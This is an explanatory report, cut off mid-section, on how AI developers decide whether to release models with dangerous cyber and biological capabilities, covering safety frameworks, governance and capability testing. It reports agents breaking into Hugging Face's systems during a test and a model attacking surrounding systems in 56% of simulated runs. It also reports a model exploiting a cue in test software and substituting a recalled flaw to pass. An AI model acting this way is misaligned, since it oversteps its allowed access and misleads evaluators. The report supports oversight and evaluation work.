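# Deciding Whether to Release or Withhold AI Models with Dangerous Capabilities

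## What does it mean to release or withhold an AI model?

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on data. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the program does its task well. For a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, the basic task is to predict the next word of a text. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, explains that the weights capture what the model has learned. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and powerful enough computers can run the model.

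A developer releases a model when it makes the model available outside its own organisation, whether to a few chosen partners or to the whole public. It withholds a finished model when it keeps the model from general availability, even if staff or selected outsiders can use it. A developer can therefore do both at once, by giving a model to a few vetted companies and to nobody else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since 2019.

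### From internal use to open weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, but a developer can let people use the model without giving them the weights. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. He distinguishes use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Use controls alone give a developer very little control, because a user who has the weights can retrain the model until the restrictions are gone.

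*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. For the strongest models, the choice is mostly between four options within that range.

The most closed option is internal deployment, where only the developer's own staff and systems use the model. At the extreme, outsiders do not know that the model exists. The developer can log every use, change the model at will and switch it off, but nobody else can study it. Solaiman's examples include Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, and she points out that the public may see only a few flattering samples from such systems.

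In a restricted release, vetted users reach the model through a service that the developer runs and can shut off. Because the weights stay on its servers, the developer can monitor requests, quickly tighten the rules, remove an ability that turns out to be dangerous, and close accounts. It cannot be sure who is using an account, since users may share passwords or screens. Vetting works much less well for downloads, because researchers share files with one another. Even a service no longer restricts access to the model if the weights leak. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and they leaked after twelve days.

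A general paid service keeps most of these controls but drops the vetting. Anyone who signs up can use the model through a website or an API (an application programming interface, which lets other programs send it requests). The developer can still monitor use, change the model and revoke access. But it has far more users and knows much less about each of them, so it relies more on safeguards that work without knowing who the user is. Refusal training makes the model turn down dangerous requests, and misuse classifiers, which are separate programs, screen requests and answers. Some users will look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model so that these safeguards fail. The developer can close a user's account but can't take back an answer the user already has. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic used both kinds of service on a single day in June 2026, putting a model called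 Fable 5 on general release and giving Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview.

The last option is to publish the weights for download. The developer then cannot see what people do with their copies, fix faults in them, or take them back. Users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data, and the Centre for Future Generations reports that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards this way by accident. Open weights also have large benefits, because independent researchers can examine the model properly and people who could never have trained such a system can build on it. However, ordinary computers cannot run the largest models. Solaiman reserves "fully open" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, as the BigScience community of over 1,000 researchers did with its language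 model BLOOM.

A developer can move from any of these options to a more open one at any time. It can usually move back too, except from open weights, which is the main reason weight publication gets so much attention. The other options still don't guarantee control. A developer that runs the service can monitor use and revoke access, but it has to do so. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a statement by eighteen experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) warn that a closed model with poor monitoring loses the safety that keeping it closed makes possible. They also found it hard to tell how often developers achieve that safety in practice.

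### Dual-use capability

A dual-use capability can serve both protective and harmful purposes. Cybersecurity is a clear example. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker could use that discovery to repair the flaw, and a criminal could use the same discovery to break into computers. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of such flaws in operating systems and browsers.

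Biologists faced this problem before developers of language models did. Some laboratories print DNA to order, which is useful for research but could in theory help someone build a biological weapon. Shevlane writes that these laboratories must therefore screen their orders, and notes calls for DNA printers with built-in locks on what they can print. Similarly, a model's advice on how a virus spreads could help a scientist or someone building a weapon. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations reported broad agreement that future models would very probably give significant help to motivated people of average expertise, with tasks ranging from creating new pathogens to carrying out automated cyberattacks.

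Shevlane argues that developers cannot simply publish the harmless part of a model, because know-how has "no sweet spot" at which the user knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. His example is a chatbot called DialoGPT. Researchers at Microsoft worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text out of it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, in which case they had the whole system. Shevlane adds that AI is dual-use on a second level, because people can modify a system designed only for good purposes until it serves bad ones. A developer that runs the model as a service has some control on both levels, since it can refuse particular requests and users. The difficulty remains, however, because an honest request and a malicious one may read the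 same.

### GPT-2, the first well-known case

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the text of 8 million web pages. It could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, though it made mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI published only a small version of the model and withheld the full one, along with the training code and the dataset.

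OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also said that other researchers could reproduce the work. The decision was meant to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give people time to discuss it. In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing a family of models one after another, with time to study the effects of each. The 124-million-parameter model (which OpenAI first reported as 117 million) had come out in February, and the 355-million and 774-million models followed in May and August. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the full release, including weights and code, to 5 November. Selected partners had the largest model from May, so for about six months GPT-2 was in what would now count as a restricted release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021)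 describes the delay as intended to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such models.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the academic reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold the large GPT-2 model as largely negative, with critics saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The Next Web quoted a researcher who complained that journalists had got early access to the results while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

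Hugh Zhang of Stanford made a more careful case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that society can control destructive technologies only by restricting access, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, as happened with Photoshop, so publicity protects people better than secrecy does. He considered GPT-2 deceptive, and thought that withholding it would damage the open culture that had made AI research so productive. He wrote that if OpenAI really wanted a delay, it should commit to a date. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, countered that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for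 the truth. Zhang's distinction has held up better than either verdict on GPT-2. By his own argument, a model that finds exploitable software flaws would be a much stronger candidate for restriction, because public awareness of break-ins does not prevent them.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. For a while, several groups also held back their own large models. But before OpenAI's final release, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had replicated the full model, and they put its weights online. They observed that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate.

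When OpenAI made the final release of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could build such models without its help. One partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. We think a lack of observed misuse proves rather little in any such case. Staged release may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous, and the lack of observed misuse is consistent with both.

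GPT-2 is now trivial beside present models. Two years ago, *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a model of its class from scratch at around $20. Developers deciding whether to release a more capable model still face the same kind of problem.

### Measuring, safeguarding, deciding

A developer with a possibly dangerous model must measure what the model can do, build safeguards (such as security for the weights, refusal training and misuse classifiers), and decide whether to release the model, to whom and on what terms. Measuring and safeguarding are difficult technical tasks. The release decision depends on both, but also on nontechnical considerations.

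The GPT-2 episode involved all three elements, a measurement, a safeguard and a decision. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's texts. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% or better. OpenAI wrote that the small rise in credibility between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the full model.

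The survey measured the difference, 0.19 points, but that last step also required judging that 0.19 points was small enough and that the model already in circulation was the right comparison. A more precise survey would not have settled either judgment. If each stage of a release becomes the baseline for the next, a developer can make a large change through small steps that each look harmless.

Bateman and colleagues say that release decisions rest on imperfect information and therefore depend on the decision-makers' tolerance for risk, which is a value judgment. Two people may agree on every test result and still disagree about release because one is more concerned about a small chance of disaster, or cares more about the people who would go without the benefits.

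Deciding whether to release a model also requires forecasting what others will do. OpenAI listed the likelihood and timing of replication among its reasons for publishing the 355-million-parameter model. Withholding a model achieves something quite different if five other groups will publish a similar one next month than if nobody else can build one for years. Testing the model itself cannot show which of these is true.

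Somebody must have the authority to decide whether to release a model. In February 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, asked how one assesses the risks and "who does this?" OpenAI ended up doing it alone. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives reasons to involve outsiders. It cites the regulation scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argued that firms lack independence and represent few people beyond their economic stakeholders, even when they are sincere about regulating themselves. The essay acknowledges that other scholars would leave the job to developers because they have the expertise and the money.

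The same essay shows that the three tasks are not perfectly separate. Harm arises from the people and institutions around a model as well as from the model itself, so somebody has to choose which harms to test for, and that choice already involves values. Developers also try to link the tasks in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which they must strengthen their safeguards or stop. The division is still useful because it helps people identify which task is causing a delay.

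For most models, measuring capabilities, adding safeguards and deciding whether to release did not cause long delays. In 2024 Bateman and colleagues knew of no compelling evidence that any major company had published an open model that it clearly should not have, though they called this judgment tentative and expected that some future models would warrant more restriction. The claim to be tested is that for those future models, past some level of capability, deciding becomes the hardest of the three tasks. A developer could measure its model accurately and safeguard it as well as anyone knows how, and still not know whether to release it. The claim would be wrong if the difficulty of deciding came mainly from poor measurements and weak safeguards, so that fixing these made the right choice clear.

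## What do the laboratories' capability thresholds require when a model crosses one?

Developers publish their capability thresholds, and the safeguards attached to each, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with such a document. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the twelve, build many of the strongest models. Their current frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026).

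### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI has two levels for each ability. At High, a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At Critical, the model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but they lie closer to OpenAI's High, since each marks the smallest set of abilities with which a model could lead to severe harm if it had no safeguards. It has also added a few lower Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic does not rank its thresholds and simply describes each one. Slightly shortened, the thresholds for biological, cyber and AI-research abilities are these:

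| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known weapons. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. | Known weapons: significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. New weapons: replaces the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop them. | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The threshold also covers nuclear and radiological weapons. |
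| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. | No threshold. | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. |
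| AI research | High: helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months. | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or has plausibly caused a doubling in the pace of AI progress. | Acceleration: has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. |

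A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A hardened system is one whose owners have made a deliberate effort to protect it.

OpenAI and Anthropic set much the same two thresholds for biological weapons. The lower one covers models that help amateurs make existing weapons, and the higher one covers models that help skilled people make new ones. In Anthropic's description of the higher threshold, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes uses the model in place of a specialist whose skills perhaps a few hundred people in the world have, and the weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more.

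This version of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber capabilities, although three months before it took effect the company withheld Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws. So a developer may withhold a model over an ability that its framework does not cover.

The thresholds for misuse measure how much a model helps compared with a baseline, and the baselines are old. OpenAI's lower biological threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's higher one compares it with the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. A model can therefore cross a threshold even if a free rival already offers the same help. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from justifying each new model by pointing to the previous one, as OpenAI partly did with the last stage of GPT-2. But the developer then learns little from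 a crossing about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already cause.

The AI-research thresholds are awkward to define because they concern the pace of a whole field. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold has a different problem, which is that a model crosses it only once it "has been used" to speed up AI development. By then, the company will already have relied on the model for some time.

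### What a crossing triggers

When a model reaches High for biology or cyber, OpenAI must, under its own rules, protect the weights and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. If staff use a model that is High for cyber on a large scale, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. To establish that its misuse safeguards are good enough, OpenAI can show that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitors would stop them before they did an unacceptable amount of harm, or that the people with access will not misuse it. The last option makes restricted release a safeguard, so OpenAI can meet its requirement by choosing its users carefully, even if the model would be easy for others to misuse.

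Anthropic's lower biological threshold triggers AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include misuse classifiers with exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights. For the higher threshold, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use. For automated AI research, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, including threats from its own staff and models.

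Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for model weights at each threshold, based on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. The biological and cyber thresholds get level 2+, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. For AI research, the threshold for accelerating it gets level 3 and the threshold for automating it gets level 4. Google DeepMind acknowledges that states might want to steal a model that greatly helps cyberattacks, but still recommends only level 2+ for the cyber threshold. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and thinks that higher security would hold back innovation too much. The company made this trade-off when it wrote the rule, long before any particular release.

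These requirements still allow a laboratory to release the model. OpenAI may release a High model once it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google DeepMind may release a model above a misuse threshold if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. In judging this, it can consider how many people will have access and whether other public models are as capable and less well protected. It may even publish the model's weights if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks.

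Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. At the threshold for new biological weapons, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not steal or jailbreak the model. Meeting that standard would probably require security around RAND's level 4. In its own plan for that threshold, Anthropic mentions only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Earlier versions of its policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026.

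OpenAI's Critical thresholds come closest to a ban. If a model crosses one, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. However, OpenAI writes that standard, so it can decide when to resume development.

### Who signs the decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The group cannot block a release by withholding its advice, because OpenAI's leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

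At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the decision. They approve each Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and decide whether its risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the normal chain of management that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The Trust can also demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers.

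Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. One outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic normally make the final decision on whether to release a model, and their companies stand to gain from releasing it. Each company's board can intervene, but usually nobody outside the company has to agree.

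### GPT-6 Astra, step by step

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cyber capability. Six months later, its tests suggested that the next model, Astra, might be Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule this out. Without waiting to be certain, it moved Astra into isolated test environments with restricted network access, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

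OpenAI was also reacting to a July incident in which agents running one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

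*Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical for cyber on 1 September, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI also built a test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a component that web browsers use. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Under expert supervision, it built a chain of attacks that took over a computer when the computer's browser opened a single file.

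In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a simulation using the hardest tasks from the cyber test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and gave the models chances to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI gave no pass mark for either test. Releasing Astra therefore required a judgment that a 91.5% refusal rate, together with misuse classifiers and monitoring, was enough for a model that can break into well-protected systems unaided.

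The rollout began on 3 September. Most users got Astra without its most advanced cyber functions, which went to a small group of testers first. OpenAI planned to extend them later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work. The Critical designation had delayed the release and shaped its terms, but the rollout began only two days after the designation.

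It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. Smaller-scale work on Astra continued in August under stricter controls. Those controls could count as the Critical standard that the framework called for, but the framework could also be read as requiring OpenAI to publish such a standard before continuing. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising the update.

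OpenAI released another model at this level, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, after holding back the intermediate GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was Critical for cyber and High for AI self-improvement, OpenAI's name for the AI-research ability. The only specific safeguard listed for High self-improvement in the 2025 framework is security for the weights, so that designation concerned how well OpenAI guarded the model far more than who could use it.

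### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which define how much risk is too much. For example, a developer might commit to limiting how much a model raises the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

The two can come apart, as a simple calculation shows. The expected number of extra attacks from a release is roughly

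*attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it)*

Suppose 200 people with access to a model would attempt an attack, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Releasing it then adds about four successful attacks. If the developer vets its users and only ten of those people get through, the release adds 0.2. If everyone can already use a substitute that gives the same 3%, the release adds none. The model's ability is the same in all three cases, so a developer cannot decide whether to release it from its capability level alone. The calculation also leaves out the benefits, such as the flaws defenders would use the model to find and repair.

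Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but think risk is much harder to estimate reliably than capability. Developers can test a model's abilities before release, but they have little data on disasters that have never happened. They therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mostly on those thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk.

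The three frameworks mostly leave out that first step. OpenAI defines severe harm but does not state what probability of it would be acceptable. "Sufficiently minimize" and "an acceptable level" are risk thresholds without numbers. Decision-makers therefore have to decide how much risk is acceptable each time, and the public cannot tell whether they apply the same standard to each model. A number would not remove the problem, since an unreliable estimate could make a release look safer than it is.

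Anthropic now promises to use its Risk Reports to assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. This is closer to what a developer has to decide when releasing a model, but it depends more on the judgment of the people who write the reports.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. The researchers published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations and their reasoning so that others can check the scores.

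Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve in every area would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. The gap between the median and the combined best practice was widest in governance, at 20% and 75%. Most companies scored zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and without that definition "acceptable" risk has no numerical limit.

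Stelling and colleagues scored whether a written commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic manages a third of its risks. They also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment. The study is most useful for showing how vague the commitments are. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that eight of twelve company policies include conditions for halting development. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as important as a pause, and that it is often unclear who has the final say.

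The companies have changed their policies substantially since then. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. It replaced fixed lists of safeguards for future models with a requirement for strong arguments, which would probably lower its score for specifying safeguards in advance. The Trust's new powers over outside review would probably raise its governance score. Google DeepMind added its governance section and the tracked levels in April. In May, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI described two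 safety reviews that a model must pass, one before moving from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The wording matters more now that governments have begun to rely on it. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A regulator could easily show that a company had released a model without a safeguard it had promised by name, but it would be much harder to show that a company had accepted more than "acceptable" risk if it had never defined the term.

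## How can anyone tell whether a model has crossed a threshold?

Capability thresholds describe what could happen with a model's help, such as an amateur making a known weapon. Nobody can test that directly without risking the harm, so developers and government institutes test something similar and infer from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold. They use automated tests, expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to make a model do something dangerous), simulated computer networks, and trials in which human beginners attempt real tasks. More realistic tests usually cost more, and testers can run them fewer times.

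### Automated tests

The cheapest test is a set of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. AISI reports that the best models now far surpass the experts in biology, but also that a model needs much more than knowledge to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

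OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory problem-solving to judge whether a model is High for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report of test results that accompanied the model, compares each score with a pass mark based on how well human experts did. On 322 virology questions, the pass mark was 31% and Astra scored 56%. On 60 questions about practical know-how, the pass mark was 80% and Astra scored 63%. However, Astra had refused many of those 60 questions because of its safety training. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra's real ability probably lies between 63% and 90%, and because the pass mark also falls in that range, the results don't show whether Astra would have passed if it had answered every question.

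OpenAI used the higher figure, which put Astra above the pass mark on three of the four tests. It suspected that two of those three were becoming saturated. A test is saturated when the strongest models score about as high as it allows, so their scores no longer show which of them is stronger. OpenAI has already retired both of its older tests for High cyber capability because they were saturated.

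A high score can also come from memory or from clues in the test software. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of known software flaws, but in one task it failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given. It completed the task by recalling a different published flaw and using that instead. In a biology test, some versions of the model worked out how many of the answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test software. OpenAI has since built more tests from unpublished data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that uses 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them. A model cannot have memorised those results, but the sample is small.

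Someone also has to choose the pass marks. OpenAI relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts to set them for its newest tests of Critical biological ability, and it says this was difficult.

### Expert red-teaming

Specialists can test a model on real software and notice things that an automated test would miss. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a hardened version of a widely used browser and a hardened operating system core. They supervised the work but could not contribute ideas. Astra produced its first working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. An automated test might have recorded the first result as a full success.

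A success like this proves that a model can do something at least once, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because other experts might have succeeded with better tools or more time. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

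One of the two ways to reach OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold is to develop attacks on "many" hardened systems without human help. OpenAI's experts reported success against two hardened targets, while Irregular reported no successes. The Critical designation therefore doesn't follow directly from the results. OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give each set of tests and how many systems count as "many".

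Outside experts also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports mixed changes in biological ability but no distinct jump. The testing still made a difference, because SecureBio noticed that an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests on one of its tests, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

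### Simulated networks

A real cyberattack takes many steps, and a mistake in one can stop the rest. To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

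In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

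These results are good evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack without help. They are weaker evidence about harm, because AISI made the networks easier to attack than many real ones. The model starts with access to the network, faces no human defenders and few defensive tools, and is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, and plans to build test networks with monitoring and live responses to attacks.

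### What ten runs can establish

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of the ten April runs, but its true success rate, meaning its rate over a very large number of runs, could be quite different from 30%. The 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to about 65%. A model with a true rate of about 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of about 65% would succeed three or fewer times just as rarely.

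A model with a true success rate of *p* fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This is 2.5% when *p* is about 31%, so a model that fails all ten times might still succeed in almost a third of a longer series of runs.

| Successes in ten runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

This uncertainty is a problem for a threshold, which requires a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it completes the attack in at least half of its runs. Three successes in ten would suggest that it hasn't, but a true rate of 50% is well inside the interval. If the threshold were 10%, the same result would suggest that the model had crossed it, but the interval starts at 7%, so the true rate could still be below the threshold. Two honest testers could run the same model ten times each and reach opposite conclusions.

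The improvement from three successes to six could also be due to chance. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. However, the later version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it was stronger.

More runs narrow the interval, but slowly. Thirty successes in 100 runs would still leave it at about 21% to 40%. If a model failed every run, testers would need about 35 runs to bring the upper end down to 10%, and about 370 to bring it to 1%. AISI allowed each run on its ranges up to 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes), so hundreds of runs would be expensive.

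Even a precise success rate would not show whether a model has crossed one of OpenAI's cyber thresholds, because they describe what a model can do but not how often it must succeed. An attacker who can retry without consequence needs only one success. At a true rate of 7%, ten independent attempts give about a 52% chance of at least one. A low rate is therefore still worrying if nobody is watching the network, but much less so if the first failed attempt alerts the defenders. The interval also reflects only random variation between runs on the same network, so even a thousand runs on The Last Ones would not show how a model performs on a network with a different design.

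### Trials with human beginners

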